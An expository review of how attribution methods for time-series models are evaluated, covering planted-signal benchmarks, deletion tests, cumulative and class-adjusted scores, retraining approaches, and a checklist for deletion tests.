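Ismail and colleagues made 70 datasets, each with 50 variables and 50 time steps, by combining ten signal designs with seven kinds of background. In some designs the signal was a box that stayed in the middle of the grid of variables and time steps, and in others the box moved. Some signals covered only a few time steps or a few variables. The researchers trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks and applied ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, Deep SHAP and occlusion.

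The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost all variables at those steps, whether or not they contained the signal. Many results were little better than a random ranking, and those for the LSTM were not clearly different from random. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did.

A convolutional network that treated the grid as a picture gave better maps of the same data, with attributions that picked out the informative cells. Attributions for a temporal convolutional network, which slides its filters only along the time axis, highlighted whole time steps. Ismail and colleagues also turned pictures of handwritten digits into series. The maps were readable when a picture became one variable with 784 steps, but harder to interpret when it became two variables with 392 steps or 28 variables with 28 steps. They concluded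 that attribution methods fail when time and variables are mixed, but did not determine the exact mechanism.

Some of these bad maps may be faithful. Suppose heart rate is informative only at hour 5 and temperature only at hour 20. A network adds the two variables at each hour, then uses the sums for hours 5 and 20. The temperature at hour 5 is noise, but the network responds to it as strongly as to the heart rate, so a faithful attribution has to highlight both. Recurrent and temporal convolutional networks also combine the variables at each step, although in many mixtures, which could explain why the type of network mattered more than the attribution method. A user can test this by changing only the noise cells at an informative time step and checking whether the output changes.

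### Scoring time first and variables second

Ismail and colleagues' remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of an existing attribution method:

1. Set all variables at one time step to zero, recompute the attribution and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. The total is the time step's score.
2. For each time step whose score is above a threshold, do the same for one variable at a time.
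3. Multiply the time score by the variable score to get the score of the cell.

The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for the temporal convolutional network.

| Method | Box in the middle | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling clearly helped the plain gradient, raising the area under its precision curve from 0.328 to 0.381. The result is still poor, since cells chosen at random would have a precision of at least 0.35 if the box in the middle was one of the larger ones. Rescaling did not improve the maps from SmoothGrad.

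The method also takes a lot of computation. If 5 of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, explaining one prediction takes 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 extra attributions. A faster version scores each time step once and each variable once, which takes only 100. But it can't represent the example in which heart rate matters at hour 5 and temperature at hour 20. Both hours and both variables would get high scores, so all four combinations would too. A planted box is an easy case for this version, because every informative variable is informative at the same time steps.

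*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) makes the calculation faster by measuring changes in the model's output instead of changes in an attribution. A cell's score is the effect of replacing that cell times the normalized effect of replacing its whole time step. In their experiments, it was 32 to 367 times faster than temporal saliency rescaling with integrated gradients. It had the best average rank among 11 methods on each of three real datasets, but Islam and Fox judged it only by masking inputs. There is no evidence from planted signals that it distinguishes variables better.

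The multiplication can also make WinTSR rank important cells low. If two readings at the same hour have opposite effects that cancel, like the pooled events in TimeSHAP, the hour gets the lowest possible time score, and both readings rank low.

### Interventions on artificial birds

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published a framework that defines the correct attribution by what the model does when part of the input is missing, so it doesn't need to assume that the model uses the whole signal.

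One test uses artificial pictures of birds, whose class depends on the combination of parts such as the beak, tail and wings. Removing a part and rerunning the model shows how much that part contributed to the output. The training data also include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble pictures the model was trained on.

To get a time series, they traced the outline of each bird's silhouette and recorded each point's distance from the center, for up to 1,251 steps. To remove a wing from the series, they erased it from the picture and traced the outline again. They used the same center, which keeps the distances comparable, but removing a wing can also change the outline's length and shift all later points. The change in the model's output may include the effect of that shift.

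The model for the series, a relative of ROCKET, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.63 on the 47 classes. The low score matters less here than in a planted-signal test because the correct attribution here describes the model's behavior, including its mistakes.

The study covers nine attribution methods across images, tables and time series, but tests only four of them on time series. One of the four is RISE, which hides random stretches of the series and scores each step by the model's average output when that step is visible. Another is TSHAP, which appears in two versions.

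| Method | Similarity (1 is perfect) | AUC (0.5 is random) | KL divergence (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| TSHAP, window | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| TSHAP, region of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

Similarity measures how much two maps overlap when each has a total weight of 1. Even RISE therefore put only about half its weight in the right places.

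Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think RISE did well because it directly measures the effect of hiding stretches of a series, and that LIME's local linear models capture some of the patterns. They suggest Kernel SHAP failed because it treated every time step as an independent feature and had a very small background set. But LIME also treated each step as a separate feature, using its standard setup for tables. Kernel SHAP's similarity of 0.007 is what a map would get if it put all its weight on about nine of 1,251 equally important steps. That looks more like a problem with the software's settings or the number of samples than with SHAP values themselves.

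The definition of the correct answer also favors some methods. For tables, the framework lowers one variable at a time by a hundredth of its range and records the change in output. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the plain gradient should do well. Its similarity to the correct answer was 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients and 0.560 for LIME. For the bird series, the correct answer comes from removing one part at a time, which is a form of occlusion. A test based on occlusion would count the unequal scores that integrated gradients gives the alarm's two readings as an error, although they differ from the occlusion scores only because the two methods measure different things.

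The ranking of LIME and SHAP also depends on the test. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) tested both methods on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars, where SHAP scored 26% higher than LIME on average.

### Learned masks on Switch-Feature and State

Jang and colleagues tested TIMING and other methods on two widely used artificial datasets with three variables each. In both, a hidden state changes over time and determines which variable sets the probability of a positive label. The correct attribution map therefore marks only that variable's cell at each time step.

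The table shows the areas under the precision and recall curves. ContraLSP, like Dynamask and ExtremalMask, learns a mask for each input. The State results for ContraLSP come from *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents that reprints the TIMING results.

| Method | Switch-Feature: precision | Switch-Feature: recall | State: precision | State: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.949 | 0.391 | 0.944 | 0.333 |
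| DeepLIFT | 0.918 | 0.432 | 0.926 | 0.359 |
| FIT | 0.522 | 0.437 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Dynamask | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.335 | 0.506 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.557 | 0.012 |
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.495 | 0.015 |

On Switch-Feature, ExtremalMask and ContraLSP recovered the planted signal best. TIMING scored 0.926 for precision and 0.434 for recall, almost the same as integrated gradients. But on State, ExtremalMask and ContraLSP missed nearly all of the signal, while LIME had the best precision and FIT the best recall.

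The recall figures also depend on how evenly a method spreads its scores. *TimeSAE* defines area under recall over all thresholds for calling a cell important. Suppose two cells contain the signal and all others score 0. A mask that gives both cells 1 has an area of 1. An attribution that gives them 1 and 0.2 has an area of 0.6, because it misses the second cell at every threshold above 0.2. Both rank the signal cells above all the others, but the measure favors masks with values close to 0 or 1.

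The datasets have more serious weaknesses. The model doesn't receive the hidden state and must infer that state from all three variables, so a faithful attribution may highlight cells that the test counts as wrong. The labels are also partly random. With the published settings for Switch-Feature, even the best possible model would predict only about 70% of them correctly, so you can't check that a model uses the signal by looking for high accuracy.

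In State, the third variable is the one that matters about 90% of the time. A map that always highlighted the third variable, without using the model, would have a precision and recall of about 0.9. No method in the table comes close to that recall. Comparisons on these datasets should include such a fixed map as well as a random one.

Other planted signals give different rankings. In the TimeX++ study, Zheng and colleagues measured an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.752 for integrated gradients and 0.220 for Dynamask on the FreqShapes dataset. *ShapeX* (2025) explains an LSTM on series with planted shapes by scoring whole segments. It reached 0.742 on one of these datasets, compared with 0.475 for integrated gradients and 0.400 for Dynamask. A method that scores segments has an advantage when the signal is itself a segment, so users should choose a test whose signal resembles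 what they expect in their own data.

### When planted signals and deletion disagree

A method can locate a planted signal well and still do poorly in a deletion test. In Jang and colleagues' deletion test on Switch-Feature, TIMING scored 0.208 and integrated gradients 0.196, ahead of ExtremalMask at 0.174 and ContraLSP at 0.158. Ismail and colleagues also found that the methods whose top-ranked cells reduced accuracy fastest when removed often had the lowest precision and recall.

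Baer and colleagues studied this disagreement with eight datasets, each with one variable and 150 time steps. They planted level shifts, pulses, sine waves or trends in random noise. The signal in class 1 was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. They explained the predictions of two kinds of convolutional network with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. The networks were at least 90% accurate, except one that reached 72% when the classes differed in pulse height.

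The deletion test compares the model's confidence after removing the highest-scoring steps with its confidence after removing the same number of lowest-scoring steps. Attributions for class 1 did better on the planted-signal test in seven of the eight datasets, while those for class 0 did better on the deletion test in six. For individual series, the average correlation between the two tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

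For example, with one of the networks and sine waves of different heights, all three attribution methods located the stronger wave better than the weaker one. But when zeros replaced the deleted steps, all three did better on the weaker wave.

A stronger signal stands out more from the same noise, which may explain why the methods located it better. The deletion results may reflect the missingness bias described earlier. If the network classifies altered series as class 1, deleting steps from a class 1 series barely changes the prediction, however good the attribution is.

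The planted-signal scores are not fully reliable either. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may recognize a level shift from the jumps at its ends, so an attribution that highlights only those jumps could be faithful despite its low recall. They also seem to have standardized each series separately, which would let the background reveal the class. So neither test can show which attributions are more faithful here, but their disagreement is a good reason to report results for each class separately, since an average over both classes would have hidden it.

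## Testing attributions by deleting inputs

Real data contain no planted signal, so the usual test relies on how the model itself responds. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-ranked features should move the output a lot, while removing the lowest-ranked ones should hardly move it. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the features of an input by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature and run the model. Then replace the next one too, and so on, recording the output each time.
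3. Go back to the original input and do the same from the lowest-ranked feature upwards.
4. Compare the two curves of outputs.

Suppose a model gives a patient a sepsis risk of 0.90.

| Features removed | Risk, highest first | Risk, lowest first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The average gap between the curves, called the degradation score, is 0.51. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for random rankings. The lowest-first curve is needed because replacement values can disturb a model whichever inputs they replace. If the risk fell equally fast in both orders, the score would be 0, however steep the curves were.

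Many studies instead delete a fixed share of the features at once. Sarpong and Commey list two measures based on this. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the fall when only the top features remain. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Some tests measure the fall in the model's accuracy, which depends on the true labels, rather than the fall in its output. If a pump-fault detector relies on the jolt from switching the sensor on, deleting the jolt may make the detector more accurate. An attribution that correctly marks the jolt as important would then score badly. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the change in the prediction.

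For a time series, the user must also choose whether to delete single steps or longer runs. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, describe both versions and warn that a deletion test favors attributions that match its way of deleting. Deleting a run around the highest-scoring step suits methods that highlight runs, but it misses important steps elsewhere. Deleting single steps leaves much of their information in the neighboring readings. *TempShap* gives an extreme case, where one input is a copy of another. Removing either copy has little effect because the other still supplies the same information, so even a correct ranking scores poorly until both are deleted.

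### What an average hides

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares deleting time steps in attribution order with deleting them in random order on 30 sales series. Attribution order made the forecasts worse much faster on average, but the standard deviation of this advantage across series was about as large as its mean. If the advantage is normally distributed, random order would do better for about one series in six. The result is strong evidence that the method beats chance on average, but much weaker evidence that it does so for any single forecast.

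Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, show the same problem with Deep SHAP. They used artificial series whose class depended on a short burst of fast oscillation, and deleted the 15% of time steps that Deep SHAP ranked highest. The average normalized fall in the output was 0.66. In two of their four example series, however, the output barely moved, and the highlighted steps were scattered across the whole series instead of marking the burst.

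Wei and colleagues recommend plotting the falls for all series. They add that a small fall doesn't always mean a bad attribution, because the series may lie so far from the boundary between classes that deleting a few steps can't change the prediction much.

### Opposite effects cancel

Suppose four cells make additive contributions of +5, −5, +1 and +1 to a model's output. A good attribution ranks the two cells with large effects first. But removing those two cells together leaves the output unchanged, while removing the other two changes it by 2. An attribution that ranks the cells with small effects first therefore scores better on the deletion test.

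Jang and colleagues' remedy is to delete the cells one at a time, in order of the absolute size of their scores, and add up the size of every change along the way:

cumulative score = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, summed over k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

Here xₖ is the input after k deletions, F returns the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. In the example with four cells and a single output, the large effects now add up to 5 + 5 = 10 and the small ones to 1 + 1 = 2. With two classes, a change of 0.1 in the predicted risk counts as 0.2, because both probabilities change by 0.1.

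They applied the score to a recurrent network that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. The table compares the score with comprehensiveness. TIMING, their own version of integrated gradients, keeps random stretches of the series at their true values.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, 20% of cells deleted at once | Cumulative score, 50 cells deleted one by one |
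|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| LIME | −0.003 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.001 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.004 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP falls from second place to last, and integrated gradients rises from fourth to second. Jang and colleagues attribute this to how ExtremalMask and ContraLSP score cells that count against the prediction. Both tend to give such cells a score of zero, so the cells they rank highest all push the prediction in the same direction and their effects don't cancel. The two columns also differ in the number of deleted cells, so cancellation may not explain the whole reversal.

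The signs of the scores can greatly affect the result of a deletion test. Deleting the top 10% of cells by the absolute size of their integrated gradients scores left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. When the same scores were ranked from most positive to most negative, deleting the top 10% left 85.5% unchanged, well below ExtremalMask's 93.0%.

The cumulative score fixes a fault, but there are reasons to be cautious about TIMING's lead. Jang and colleagues proposed both the score and the method that does best on it. They also replaced deleted cells with zeros, the baseline that integrated gradients and TIMING use. Both methods tend to give low attributions to cells already close to zero, and setting those cells to zero changes little.

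Most of TIMING's lead on the hospital records disappears when deleted cells are replaced with averages. With 50 cells deleted, integrated gradients scored 0.172 and TIMING 0.177. With 10% of the cells deleted, they scored 0.243 and 0.250, with standard errors of 0.015, and GradientSHAP also scored 0.250.

TIMING kept its lead on some other data. With average replacement, it scored 1.259 on simulated boiler faults, compared with 0.759 for integrated gradients. On sensor data from silicon wafer production, the scores were 0.674 and 0.500. The wafer results were the same with zeros as with averages, presumably because standardizing had made the average zero, so testing with averages added no evidence there.

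Occlusion's cumulative score on MIMIC-III was suspiciously low, at 0.016. If occlusion replaces cells with zeros, its top-ranked cell is by definition the one whose deletion changes the prediction most. The paper says occlusion uses either zeros or random noise, so the experiment may have used noise. If it did, the score is low partly because occlusion and the test replace cells with different values.

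The cumulative score also depends on the order of deletion. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.5, and two cells each raise its log-odds by 3 while two others each lower it by 3. (Log-odds are the scale on which many classifiers add up evidence before converting it to a probability.) Alternating between positive and negative cells, starting with a positive one, moves the risk between 0.5 and 0.05 four times, for a total movement of 1.8. Deleting both positive cells first gives a total of only 1.0 for the same four cells, because the risk is already near zero before the second deletion. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating the signs inflates the score and say that methods should not use signs to order the deletions.

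If the scores are signed, a simpler way to avoid cancellation is to delete the positive cells in one run and the negative cells in another. The output should fall in the first run and rise in the second, and comparing each run with deletion in a random order shows whether the ranking helps.

### When the replacement resembles one class

The missingness bias described earlier also affects deletion tests. If the replacement values push predictions towards one class, the degradation score for series of that class can be close to zero even when the attribution is perfect.

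Baer, Grau and colleagues measured this effect on four public datasets in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025). They trained two kinds of convolutional network and computed attributions for up to 300 series per class with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion. They deleted up to half of each series, using six replacement rules and constants from −2 to 2.

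To make differences between classes visible, they subtract a penalty from the average score:

adjusted score = average score − α × Δ

Δ is half the absolute difference between two classes' average scores, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two classes. The weight α is 1 in the paper's experiments. With α = 1 and two equally large classes, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class averages. For example, if one class scores 1 and the other 0, the overall average and the penalty are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

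The table shows results for InceptionTime, one of the two networks, with zeros as replacements.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, average | Integrated gradients, adjusted | Occlusion, average | Occlusion, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

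On FordA, occlusion's respectable average of 0.205 comes from a score of about 0.41 in one class and zero in the other, so the test provided no evidence about half of the explanations. ElectricDevices seems less affected, but averaging over all pairs of its seven classes can hide a large difference between two classes.

The replacement rules with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes. The adjusted score also depended on the constant used as a replacement. For occlusion applied to InceptionTime on FordB, it was 0.015 when the constant was 0, 0.039 when it was 0.5 and −0.076 when it was −1. Judged by the last score alone, occlusion would seem to rank the time steps in the wrong order, although the attributions were the same in all three tests.

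Some classes are also hard to test by deletion because the network predicts them from the absence of a pattern. If a network classifies a machine as healthy because it detects no fault pattern, a healthy recording has no such pattern to delete. A better test would insert stretches from faulty recordings and check whether the prediction changes more when they are inserted at high-scoring positions than at low-scoring ones. Baer and colleagues similarly suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

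The penalty shows that the classes' scores differ but not why. The replacement may cause the difference, or the attributions may be worse for one class, as the group's later experiments with planted signals suggest. Reporting each class's score is therefore more informative than reporting the adjusted score alone.

### Retraining and training with masks

Deletion also creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so the output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because information was lost.

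An early remedy was to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced "remove and retrain", or ROAR, which deletes the top-ranked features from both the training and the test data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far the accuracy falls. The altered test inputs then resemble the data the model was trained on. To reduce the effect of chance, ROAR trains five models for each method and level of deletion, so comparing ten methods at five levels takes 250 training runs.

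Another drawback is that retraining measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data, which can differ from what the original model used. If two sensors record the same temperature and the original model reads only the first, a faithful attribution ranks the first one highest. After that sensor is deleted, the new model learns to read the second and stays just as accurate. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all redundant inputs are gone.

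The positions of the deleted features can also reveal the class. Suppose an attribution highlights the first hour for patients with sepsis and the last hour for everyone else. A new model can then recognize sepsis from the gap in the first hour without using the remaining readings. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this "class information leakage" and shows that it significantly affects the results for popular attribution methods. Its remedy, ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy blend of neighboring values, which makes the gap hard to detect. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD have a bias related to how blurry an attribution map is.

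In 2023, Turbé and colleagues instead added altered series to the training data of the model they wanted to explain, as Wei and colleagues describe. They could then run the deletion test on the same model that they explained and used for predictions, because it had already learned to handle altered inputs. This works well for a model that is still being built, but not for one already in use, because retraining it with altered series would produce a different model.

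### Using a second model to score the explanations

A compromise is to keep the original model unchanged and train one extra model for the test. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes an early version for images, Eval-X, whose scoring model is trained on images with a random half of their pixels masked.

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that predict a user's next action from past ones. Model A trains on complete histories, and the attribution methods explain its predictions. Model B has the same architecture, but each event in its training data has a 5% chance of being blank. The test sorts the events in a history by their attribution scores for model A and divides them into groups that each contain 5% of the events. It then blanks one group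 at a time and records model B's output.

The result is the correlation between a group's average score and model B's average output without that group. If the attributions are good, blanking a high-scoring group leaves a low output, so the best possible value is −1. The table shows results for a convolutional network. In the video task, the network predicts whether a user will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds, and in the film task it predicts which film the user will rate next.

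| Method | Videos, 100 events | Videos, 1,000 events | Films, 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

Integrated gradients still performed well on long histories, while Kernel SHAP and especially LIME got worse. This may be because these two methods estimate 1,000 scores from a limited number of masks, but Pandey and colleagues don't state how many they used. LIME did well on films, so it doesn't fail on all sequences.

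The test also showed that a transformer's raw attention weights, which some people use as explanations, were badly misleading on 100-event video histories. They had a correlation of +0.93, so blanking the events with the most attention left the highest outputs.

The near-perfect correlation of −0.97 comes from only about 20 groups, and the output for each group is an average over all test histories, so errors in individual explanations can cancel. Pandey and colleagues also combine the scores within each event's embedding into a single number that can't be negative. An event that strongly lowered the prediction can therefore rank near the top, even though blanking it should raise the output. Adding up the scores within each event's embedding would keep the sign.

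A bigger problem is that model B's responses may not be evidence about model A. Suppose a user watched two nearly identical videos, and model A uses only the later one. Model B has learned to cope with missing events, so it may use both. Blanking the later video might lower model A's output by 0.20 and model B's by only 0.10. An attribution that gives all the credit to the later video is faithful to model A but does worse when tested on model B than one that splits the credit.

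Pandey and colleagues don't report whether the two models agree. A user can check this by running both on the same complete and partly blank histories. If their outputs change in similar ways, model B is a reasonable substitute. If they differ, model A may be reacting to unfamiliar inputs or the models may use different information, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone free to choose the model could avoid the problem by deploying model B and explaining its predictions instead, provided it is accurate enough.

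### Deletion tests on hospital records

Fan and colleagues compared six attribution methods and a random ranking on three clinical tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They used three kinds of network for each task, giving nine combinations, and explained about 1,000 random samples. They ranked the methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

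| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat LIME | Beat Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than a random ranking in three of the nine combinations. For DeepLIFT, all three involved networks with attention layers. LIME was run with only 200 altered copies per prediction, which may be too few for records with many events, so its result doesn't show how well it would do with more computation.

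The Chefer method, which weights a network's attention by its gradients, beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where the network had attention layers, and was about 15 times faster. Together with the recommendation benchmark, this is decent evidence that gradient-based methods are a good first choice for such networks. But in that benchmark, the score of a similar attention method on an ordinary transformer weakened from −0.83 with 100 events to −0.31 with 1,000, so the method needs testing on histories as long as the ones it will explain.

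The clinical study may have all three faults. Fan and colleagues delete many features at once, so opposite effects can cancel out. They run the original networks on the altered records, and they don't say what replaced the removed values.

The classes are also extremely unequal. For ketoacidosis, the transformer's accuracy of 99.68% and F1 score of 0.094 imply that fewer than four in 1,000 test cases had the condition, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only a few. The results for this task therefore show almost entirely how well the methods explain predictions for patients without ketoacidosis, although a doctor would mostly want explanations of predictions that a patient has the condition.

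### A checklist for deletion tests

- Include a random ranking, averaged over several shuffles. If the attribution highlights runs of time steps, delete random runs of the same length, because scattered single deletions create more artificial jumps. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) also includes the reversed ranking, which should do worse than random.
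- Use at least two replacements, one of which differs from the attribution method's own baseline. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of images, uses two because the results can be sensitive to such settings. If the order of the methods changes with the replacement, report both orders.
- Report results for each class, along with the share of individual series in which the attribution beat the random ranking. If one class scores near zero, try a replacement that pushes its predictions towards another class.
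- Repeat the test with new random masks for the attribution method and, if possible, with several trained copies of the model. Compare the methods within each run, since a small lead that appears in every run is more convincing than a larger one that comes from a single run.
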